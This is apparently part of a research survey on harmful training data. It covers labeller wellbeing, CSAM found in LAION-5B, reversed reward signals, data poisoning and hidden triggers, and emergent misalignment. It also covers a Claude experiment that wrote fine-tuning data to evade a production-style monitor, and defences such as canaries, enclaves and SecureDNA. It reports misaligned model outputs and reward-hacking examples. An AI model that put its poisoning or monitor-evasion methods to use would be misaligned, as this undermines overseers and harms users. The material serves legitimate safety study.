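| Hazardous drinking | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The questionnaire identified five moderators as probable PTSD cases, while the interviewers diagnosed one. It also flagged several people in the comparison group, none of whom had PTSD according to the interviews. Questionnaires therefore probably overstate PTSD in this kind of work, although they may detect distress that deserves attention anyway. The sample is too small to settle the true rate, since one case in 19 is compatible with anything from well under 1% to about 26%.

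There is better evidence that moderators were worse off in other ways. They had more severe PTSD symptoms, though these were mild on average, and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. They fared better on drinking. Both surveys included only people still doing the job, so they missed anyone who had left because of it, and moderators who were struggling may have been more willing to take part. The study can't show that moderation caused the differences.

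A developer deciding whether to replace real examples needs to know whether more exposure causes more harm. In the international sample, hours per day of distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression. Negative thoughts, avoidance and distress about intrusive memories predicted both, and a poor workplace culture predicted depression. Some of these may be symptoms rather than causes, since depressed people have more negative thoughts and may judge their workplace more harshly. Earlier surveys cited by Gauthier and colleagues, though, found more distress in people with more exposure. A developer would be unwise to assume that halving the number of passages halves the harm, or that good counselling makes the number irrelevant.

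The "data labellers" in the comparison group didn't expect distressing material in their jobs. Sama's ChatGPT teams did work much more like the moderators', for lower pay and possibly at a faster pace, and no clinical study has examined them.

### What changes when people write the attacks

Red-teamers have to help write harmful text as well as judge it, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this adds its own risks. A red-teamer may spend an hour playing a character to draw out something disturbing, then document it and start again.

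There is less evidence on red-teamers than on moderators. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed red-teamers in companies and universities about their reactions to harmful output and the support they received. Such interviews can show how problems arise but not how common they are. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that employers and others often look down on, and asked them to get a chatbot to express prejudice against people like themselves. Each session lasted two to two and a half hours and paid $38. Questionnaires before and after the session measured mood, self-esteem, feelings about the group and awareness of stigma.

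The participants used their experience of discrimination to find ways of exposing bias that an outsider might miss. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also felt more capable and empowered because they saw themselves as protecting others from the system. A synthetic dataset would spare them the stress but lose their knowledge, which matters most for subtle harms that a model may not recognise.

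The study covered one short session, which is weak evidence about months of full-time work. For good ethical reasons, Kim and colleagues also turned away seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma, so the study excluded some of the people most likely to suffer. Without a comparison group, it can't separate the effect of red teaming from that of spending two hours thinking about a painful subject.

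### Whether synthetic data spares anyone

When a model writes the harmful examples, nobody has to search for real ones, but someone may still have to check the results. Even though the attacks in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) were simulations without human participants, the researchers read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing the output. They warn that reviewers of automated red teaming face exposure similar to that of people who do it by hand. They base this warning on their own experience rather than a measurement.

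Each text may involve similar exposure, but people can read far fewer of them. Suppose a developer generates 100,000 labelled examples and reads 300 at random. If all 300 labels are right, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. At the pace Sama's workers described, reading 300 passages takes between one and two shifts. The required sample size depends on how much certainty the developer wants and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, whereas labelling real examples by hand means reading every one.

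Three things increase the number of examples people must read. If the sample contains errors, someone has to read more to find out what went wrong. The 300 examples also reveal little about any single type of harm, and checking 300 for each of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories would mean reading 882,000 requests. A developer who wants to know how the classifier performs on real abuse also still needs people to label some.

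Automatic checking can take over part of this work. The debating judges in BARRED replaced human labellers for training data, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards needed only 518 labelled answers. But a judge may share the generator's blind spots, and a person who reads only a small sample may not notice.

It is also unclear whether invented material is less distressing to read. Some of what Sama's staff labelled was already fiction. One employee asked OpenAI how to label an explicit story about comic-book characters that began as rape and later described the victim as responding, and the documents contain no answer. Fiction can also be disturbing, and the studies here did not compare people reading real and synthetic examples. The clearest benefit of synthetic data is therefore that people read less harmful material, but the evidence on whether reading less of it reduces illness is mixed.

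### Abuse images in LAION-5B

A developer can also collect harmful material without meaning to. LAION, a nonprofit, published LAION-5B, an index of links to some 5.8 billion images on the web. Several developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child abuse images.

For Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, the Stanford researchers had to work without looking at the images. According to IT World Canada, they sent matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. The researchers found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside checks confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024).

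That is roughly one suspected image in every two million. A person who looked at a million random images would probably find none. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 5.8 million harmless images along with the 3,000. Matching against known images is far more practical, but it misses new ones, so the count is a minimum. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) also reports that the researchers examined only a small part of the material that large models train on.

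LAION withdrew its datasets, citing "an abundance of caution" (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 it released a cleaned version with thousands of links removed. Withdrawal is a weak remedy for an open dataset because nobody hosts all of the images in one place, and anyone who had already downloaded the index or the pictures could keep them. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training.

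Thiel's group thought the images were probably making image generators better able to produce harmful content and adding to the harm to victims who appeared repeatedly. The added harm to victims follows from the images' presence in the dataset. The effect on generators is harder to establish by inspecting the dataset, because generators can also produce harmful content by combining lawful material, and only controlled training experiments can separate the two causes.

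Developers who collect data at web scale get some harmful material without seeking it, as happened with LAION-5B. Removing it takes a tool that recognises harm, and for LAION-5B that tool depended on records of real abuse that authorised organisations had already collected.

### Harm scores with the sign reversed

The remaining two failures could have happened without a harm corpus. A harm score can be used to steer a system toward harmful output as well as away from it.

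In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with drug-design software in which one model proposes molecules and others score them, penalizing predicted toxicity. When the group rewarded predicted toxicity instead, the system proposed some 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. According to a review of AI in cancer research, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, these included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity.

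Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The new ones may be less toxic than predicted, or impossible to make, because a search for extreme scores also turns up molecules that the model has scored wrongly. The known agents are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the search had reached a region of dangerous molecules. The review treats the experiment as evidence of how easily someone can redirect such a system, rather than of how toxic these particular molecules were. The group published it as a warning and left out operational details.

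OpenAI had made a similar change by accident a few years earlier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. The training score had two parts:

score = reward − *β* × drift

Drift measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing (technically, the KL divergence), and *β* sets the weight of the penalty for drift. Without the penalty, the model finds strings of nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

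A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty. Training therefore pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping its English natural. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and *β* = 1. It assumes that the first reversal applied to the whole score and the second restored the drift penalty's original sign, which fits what happened.

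| Continuation | Reward | Drift | Intended score | Whole score reversed | Score with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, fluent | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit, fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | **11** | −9 |

Labellers were told to rate sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. A bug made this low-rated text the training target, and the model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even after innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a training run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker stop the production line. That would have helped only if labellers were seeing the output during training, so some of them probably spent that night rating it with no way to make it stop.

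For this project, OpenAI had asked people to choose cheerful text and told them briefly what to reject. It hadn't collected a set of harmful examples. A reward model built from synthetic examples or a written policy could be reversed in the same way, because the reversal needs only the score and a model that can produce low-scoring text.

The kind of data may still affect how much damage a reversed score can do. The toxicity model predicted a physical property of molecules, so reversing it pointed towards real poisons. If someone reversed a classifier that can't tell a working weapons recipe from a faulty one, it would mostly reward text that looks like a recipe. This is an argument for keeping working details out of classifiers' training data, as long as the classifiers can still catch harmful requests without them.

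There is also an argument for guarding the model that scores harmful examples, as well as the examples themselves. Anthropic published its red-team transcripts in 2022 but did not release the model that scored them, although anyone with enough labelled conversations can train another.

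## Experiments on harmful data that leaks into training, and safer storage

A stored harm corpus can also do damage if someone trains a chatbot on it. A thief might do this deliberately, or it might happen by accident if a web crawler picks up the files or a developer reusing an old dataset mistakes its harmful replies for answers to imitate. Red-team datasets are especially easy to misuse because many already consist of conversations in which an assistant misbehaves.

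### A hundred harmful examples

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chatbot on a small number of harmful examples could undo its safety training, and that even fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken it. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on three small open chatbots. After training on 100 harmful examples, the chatbots complied with 88% to 95% of harmful test requests.

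Shrinking a corpus from 40,000 examples to 1,000 therefore does little to reduce this risk. But public datasets already contain more than enough examples to remove a chatbot's refusals, so stealing another dataset gives an attacker little extra help. The theft is more serious if the stolen answers contain working details that the model hadn't learned.

An accidental leak would probably mix a little harmful text into a lot of ordinary text. When An and colleagues trained a chatbot on maths problems and added harmful material to 1% of the examples, it complied with 31.8% of harmful requests, rising to 51.5% when they added harmful material to 5%. Fine-tuning may explain part of this, since the same chatbot complied with 20.5% of harmful requests after training on ordinary dialogue summaries. Two commercial-style filters that judge each example as a whole caught far fewer harmful passages when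 ordinary material surrounded them. A developer who filters a reused corpus should therefore check individual passages as well as whole records.

Larger models may need less exposure to harmful data to learn harmful behaviour. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned such behaviour more readily from slightly contaminated data.

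### Emergent misalignment

Training on one kind of bad answer can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of the answers told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity.

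The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned from what the answers implied about the assistant as well as from the code. But in Enkhbayar's experiment, a model trained on insecure code with warnings still wrote insecure code. A harmless context may prevent the wider change in behaviour without stopping the model from imitating the examples.

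Later experiments produced the effect in other models and with other kinds of training. Evans (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, reported that it was stronger in GPT-4.1 and also appeared in reasoning models and in models with no training on human preferences. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it after reinforcement learning too. They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and cars. These models gave misaligned answers to 60% to 70% of unrelated prompts, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights June 25*.

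Data written by people had a weaker effect. It made models broadly misaligned only when the models became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Synthetic examples may therefore be more dangerous than real ones if they leak into training, although the two kinds of data probably differed in ways besides who wrote them.

It isn't obvious why a model generalises so widely when it could just learn to give bad advice about cars. Soligo (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn the narrow behaviour, but only with an added penalty for drifting from its original answers. Without the penalty, training favours general misalignment, which fits the data better and is harder to disturb. Evans suggests a compatible explanation, that training pushes the model to be malicious in one subject and nothing discourages malice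 in others.

How often the effect appears depends heavily on the model and the test. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

change = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

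A model that deceives in 50% of tests before training and 80% afterwards scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the changes.

The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The training method changed only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which might explain its low score. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose least, with no model averaging above 0.176.

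Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it changed discrimination by 0.18. A developer who suspects that harmful data has reached a training run therefore needs to test for several kinds of behaviour.

If the developer finds a problem, repairing it may take little data. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested many combinations of harmful and corrective data on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, and most of the corrective datasets reduced misalignment to a low level, whatever had caused it.

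*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is a reason for caution about such results. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the researchers could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly. They conclude that the whole phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied.

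### Data that passes screening

Developers often use a model to screen training data for harmful content. This should catch most of an ordinary harm corpus, because nobody wrote the corpus to get past that particular screen. In October 2026, an Anthropic team tested what happens when someone writes a corpus to evade the screen.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to misalign a small research model. The examples had to get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play.

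The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker would normally not have the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic says that screening is only one of its defences. Even a good monitor that wrongly passed only 0.1% of harmful documents would remove nearly all of a leaked corpus, but an attacker who could submit 10,000 harmful documents and see the results should find about ten that pass. A company that stores a harm corpus therefore has reason to guard the monitor as well.

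The results also suggest a weakness in filtering a stored corpus. People often attack chatbots by asking them to play a villain, so red-team transcripts contain a lot of role-play. A filter that makes an exception for fiction may miss these transcripts, while one that blocks all dark fiction would remove many harmless novels.

Some harmful traits may not show in the text. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model with a preference for owls can pass it on to another model trained on lists of numbers the first one generated, if both started from the same base model. Misalignment can spread this way too. This could matter for synthetic harm corpora, because a company may use its own helpful-only model to write them. If the company deleted the harmful half of such a corpus and trained a new model on the harmless half, that model might still pick up some of the helpful-only model's traits. Recording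 which model wrote each example would at least let the company avoid training a closely related model on it.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

A filter usually checks one example at a time, but an example's effect can depend on the rest of the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that had almost no effect alone but became effective when the team added clean ones.

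In their simplest experiment, they told a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, still answered everything in English. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. That copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

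In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so either one could be the cue for German. Training tends to link German to the task, because the task makes up most of each example, and this link has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation, and the name then works as a trigger in any conversation.

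Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. With *P* poisoned examples and *C* clean ones, the share of the trait that the trained model shows is

share = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qC*))

The value *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on exactly the same task. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, the formula gives a share of 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples are added. It doesn't explain why a Gemma model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

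The table shows the same pattern in other settings. The last column gives the rate after the team mixed in clean examples of the same task.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
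| Answers that cheat on the grading | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled pictures of digits | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row is the most relevant to safety. In the poisoned examples, an assistant satisfied a grading rule without doing the task properly. Each example came with an instruction that made passing the grading script the only goal. Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, so that a model links the bad behaviour to the instruction and doesn't show it otherwise.

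Under the same instruction, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and a model trained on 970 of these examples was barely worse. When clean answers replaced four-fifths of the cheating examples, the trained model's rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction its rate stayed at 4.5%, so a routine test would not have revealed the change.

The rate depended on the type of clean data. It was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matching clean answers, and 6.0% when maths problems did. The increase in misalignment is much smaller than the other effects, and the figures use the highest rate that each of three runs reached during training. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and built the poisoned data themselves, so it is unknown how often this happens by accident.

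Still, some of the same conditions could apply to a stored harm corpus. Its conversations may share a template or an opening instruction that ordinary data lacks, and a developer who reuses it will probably mix it with harmless conversations. Testing the corpus alone could then give false reassurance, so the developer would have to test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that include the corpus's formatting. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, though they haven't tested this.

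Diluting harmful data in a huge training set doesn't guarantee safety either. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was used. But those documents were designed to do this, and ordinary harmful text may have less effect.

### Defences that use harmful samples

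Deleting every harmful example would prevent leaks, but some defences need such examples. An and colleagues propose one such defence, which protects a chatbot while a developer fine-tunes it on data that may contain hidden harm. The method compares two fixed models, the original safe chatbot and a copy that the team deliberately made unsafe by training it on harmful answers.

For each token in the new data, the program calculates the probability *p* that the safe model gives it and the probability *n* that the unsafe model gives it. At the settings the team used, their formula works out to multiplying the normal training update by approximately

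2*p* / (*p* + *n*), with a maximum of 1

If the safe and unsafe models both give a token a probability of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 and the chatbot learns from the token normally. If the safe model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe model gives it 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.04 and the chatbot learns almost nothing from it. In effect, the method uses the unsafe model to find harmful passages, even in examples that a filter missed.

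The team then varied the number of harmful examples used to train the unsafe model. The table shows how often Llama 2 complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on a harmful dataset.

| Defence during fine-tuning | Unsafe examples needed by the defence | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.5% |
| Earlier method, safe model only | 0 | 37.8% |
| Safe and unsafe models | 250 | 19.8% |
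| Safe and unsafe models | 500 | 15.1% |
| Safe and unsafe models | 1,000 | 14.5% |
| Safe and unsafe models | 2,500 | 14.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred examples. The difference between using 500 and 2,500 is less than one percentage point, so a developer using this defence has little reason to keep a large corpus. Variety probably matters more than the number of examples. They came from a dataset with 19 categories of harm, and an evenly spread sample of 250 would contain only about 13 from each. An and colleagues warn that the method may fail on harms that the unsafe model never learned.

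The defence also works less well when harmful material sits inside ordinary examples. In those tests, harmful requests succeeded between 1.3% and 75.4% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the data, but always less often than with the other methods. The defence is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers, because the company controls the training. It can't stop a thief who has a copy of the model and trains it without the defence. The company must also protect the deliberately unsafe model, which could be more useful to a thief than the harmful examples.

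### Keeping stored examples out of training

Developers who need some harmful examples can still use safeguards, each for a different kind of leak, to reduce the chance that the wrong person or program gets them.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Accidental training by developers who filter for it | Thieves, and copies without the marker |
| Gated access | Downloads by crawlers and casual visitors | Approved users who share their copy |
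| Secure enclave | Reading by the people who run the computer | Information that leaves in the results |
| Hashed or encrypted hazard list | Disclosure of the list to its users | Dangerous items missing from the list |
| Proxy questions | Publication of the most dangerous knowledge | Differences between the proxy and the real danger |

A marker string, also called a canary, is a long random code that a dataset's owner puts in every file. Developers can search their training text for the code and remove any document that contains it. They can also ask a finished model to complete the code, since a model that succeeds has probably trained on text that contained it. BIG-bench, a large public set of tests for language models, includes such a marker.

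Known failures show that markers depend on careful handling. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training data anyway. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company meant to use a marker to exclude transcripts of its own experiments on deceptive AI behaviour, but a formatting problem left the marker off the files. Early versions of the model then sometimes produced details from the experiments' fictional scenarios. Such cases can't show how often markers work, because a successful exclusion leaves nothing to report.

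A marker could also help thieves, who can search for it to find harmful files. And if a developer forgets to filter, the marker will appear in the harmful examples and not in the clean ones, which is the kind of feature that Clarke and colleagues' models learned to treat as a trigger. Nobody has reported this happening with a real marker, but the risk is a reason to test a model's behaviour with the marker in the prompt.

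Encryption protects against accidental use in training even when developers don't check their data for a marker. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* describes a model trained on invented examples of AI operating weapons, and publishes sample messages only in encrypted form. A crawler that collects the file gets unreadable text. If the owner gives the key to anyone who asks, encryption still works well against accidents but does little to stop a determined person.

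Gated access lets a host decide who gets the data. The host may ask applicants to give their name and agree to terms, or have someone review each application. It can then refuse suspicious applicants and keep a record of who downloaded the files. But it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, as LAION found when it withdrew its image index. The owner has more control if the data stay on its own computers and approved researchers send their programs to run there.

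### Testing on data that nobody reads

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that decrypts data only while an approved program is running. Before sending the decryption key, the data's owner can check cryptographically which program is in the enclave. A developer could use this to test a harm classifier on a private corpus and receive only the classifier's recall and false positive rate. Neither the developer nor the company running the computer would see the examples.

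The arrangement suits testing better than training, because a test can return just two numbers, while training returns a whole model that may have memorised parts of the data. The hardware's protections can also be broken. In 2018, researchers demonstrated an attack called Foreshadow that read data from Intel's enclaves, and others have since used physical access to the machine to break newer designs.

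Companies that make DNA to order need to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms, but a readable list of the sequences of concern could guide an attacker. Ordinary hashes, which work reasonably well for known abuse images, would protect such a list poorly. Many genomes are public, so an attacker could hash every fragment of them and see which hashes match the list.

SecureDNA, a free screening system, addresses this with a secret key. In simplified form, a check has four steps:

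1. The company turns a short fragment of the order, *x*, into a number *H*(*x*), and raises it to a random power *r* that only the company knows.
2. It sends the result to the key holders, who raise it to their secret power *k* without learning *x*.
3. The company removes *r*, which leaves *H*(*x*)*ᵏ*.
4. The system compares this with a stored list, which contains *H*(*h*)*ᵏ* for every hazardous fragment *h*.

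A match shows that an order is dangerous, but no one can read the list without the key. SecureDNA splits the key among several servers, so no server can test guesses alone. The customer's order also stays private.

A secret list still catches only the fragments on it, so SecureDNA adds predicted variants of the hazardous ones. Its developers tested this on a harmless virus that infects bacteria. They protected nine fragments and let a red team design up to 21,000 altered versions of each, then measured which versions still worked. From the results, they estimated that a database built this way would block 99.999% of working variants, though this extrapolates from one virus to many others.

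In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that, in a separate test, AI protein-design software could rewrite dangerous proteins so that some other screening tools no longer recognised their genes. After the makers updated them, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers left the sensitive data and methods out of the published paper. A biosecurity organisation now reviews requests for this material and gives different users different levels of access.

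### Proxy questions

Developers also need to measure whether a model has dangerous knowledge, but a complete set of exam questions on weapons would itself be a hazard. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic researchers released in 2024, is meant to avoid this. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or a step towards it, and the researchers removed the most sensitive questions before publication. The idea is that a model without this related knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

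Anyone can run the test, but O'Brien and colleagues had to prune its biology questions because a model could often guess the answer from the choices alone. A model that knew almost no biology could therefore seem knowledgeable on the original set.

A low score can also mislead. Some methods suppress a model's knowledge without removing it, and a little retraining brings it back. If developers train a model specifically to fail these questions, its score may also stop tracking its dangerous knowledge, because the model can lose the neighbouring public knowledge and keep some of the dangerous kind. Checking for this requires comparing the public scores with scores on a secret set of more dangerous questions, which needs the same protection as any other harm corpus.
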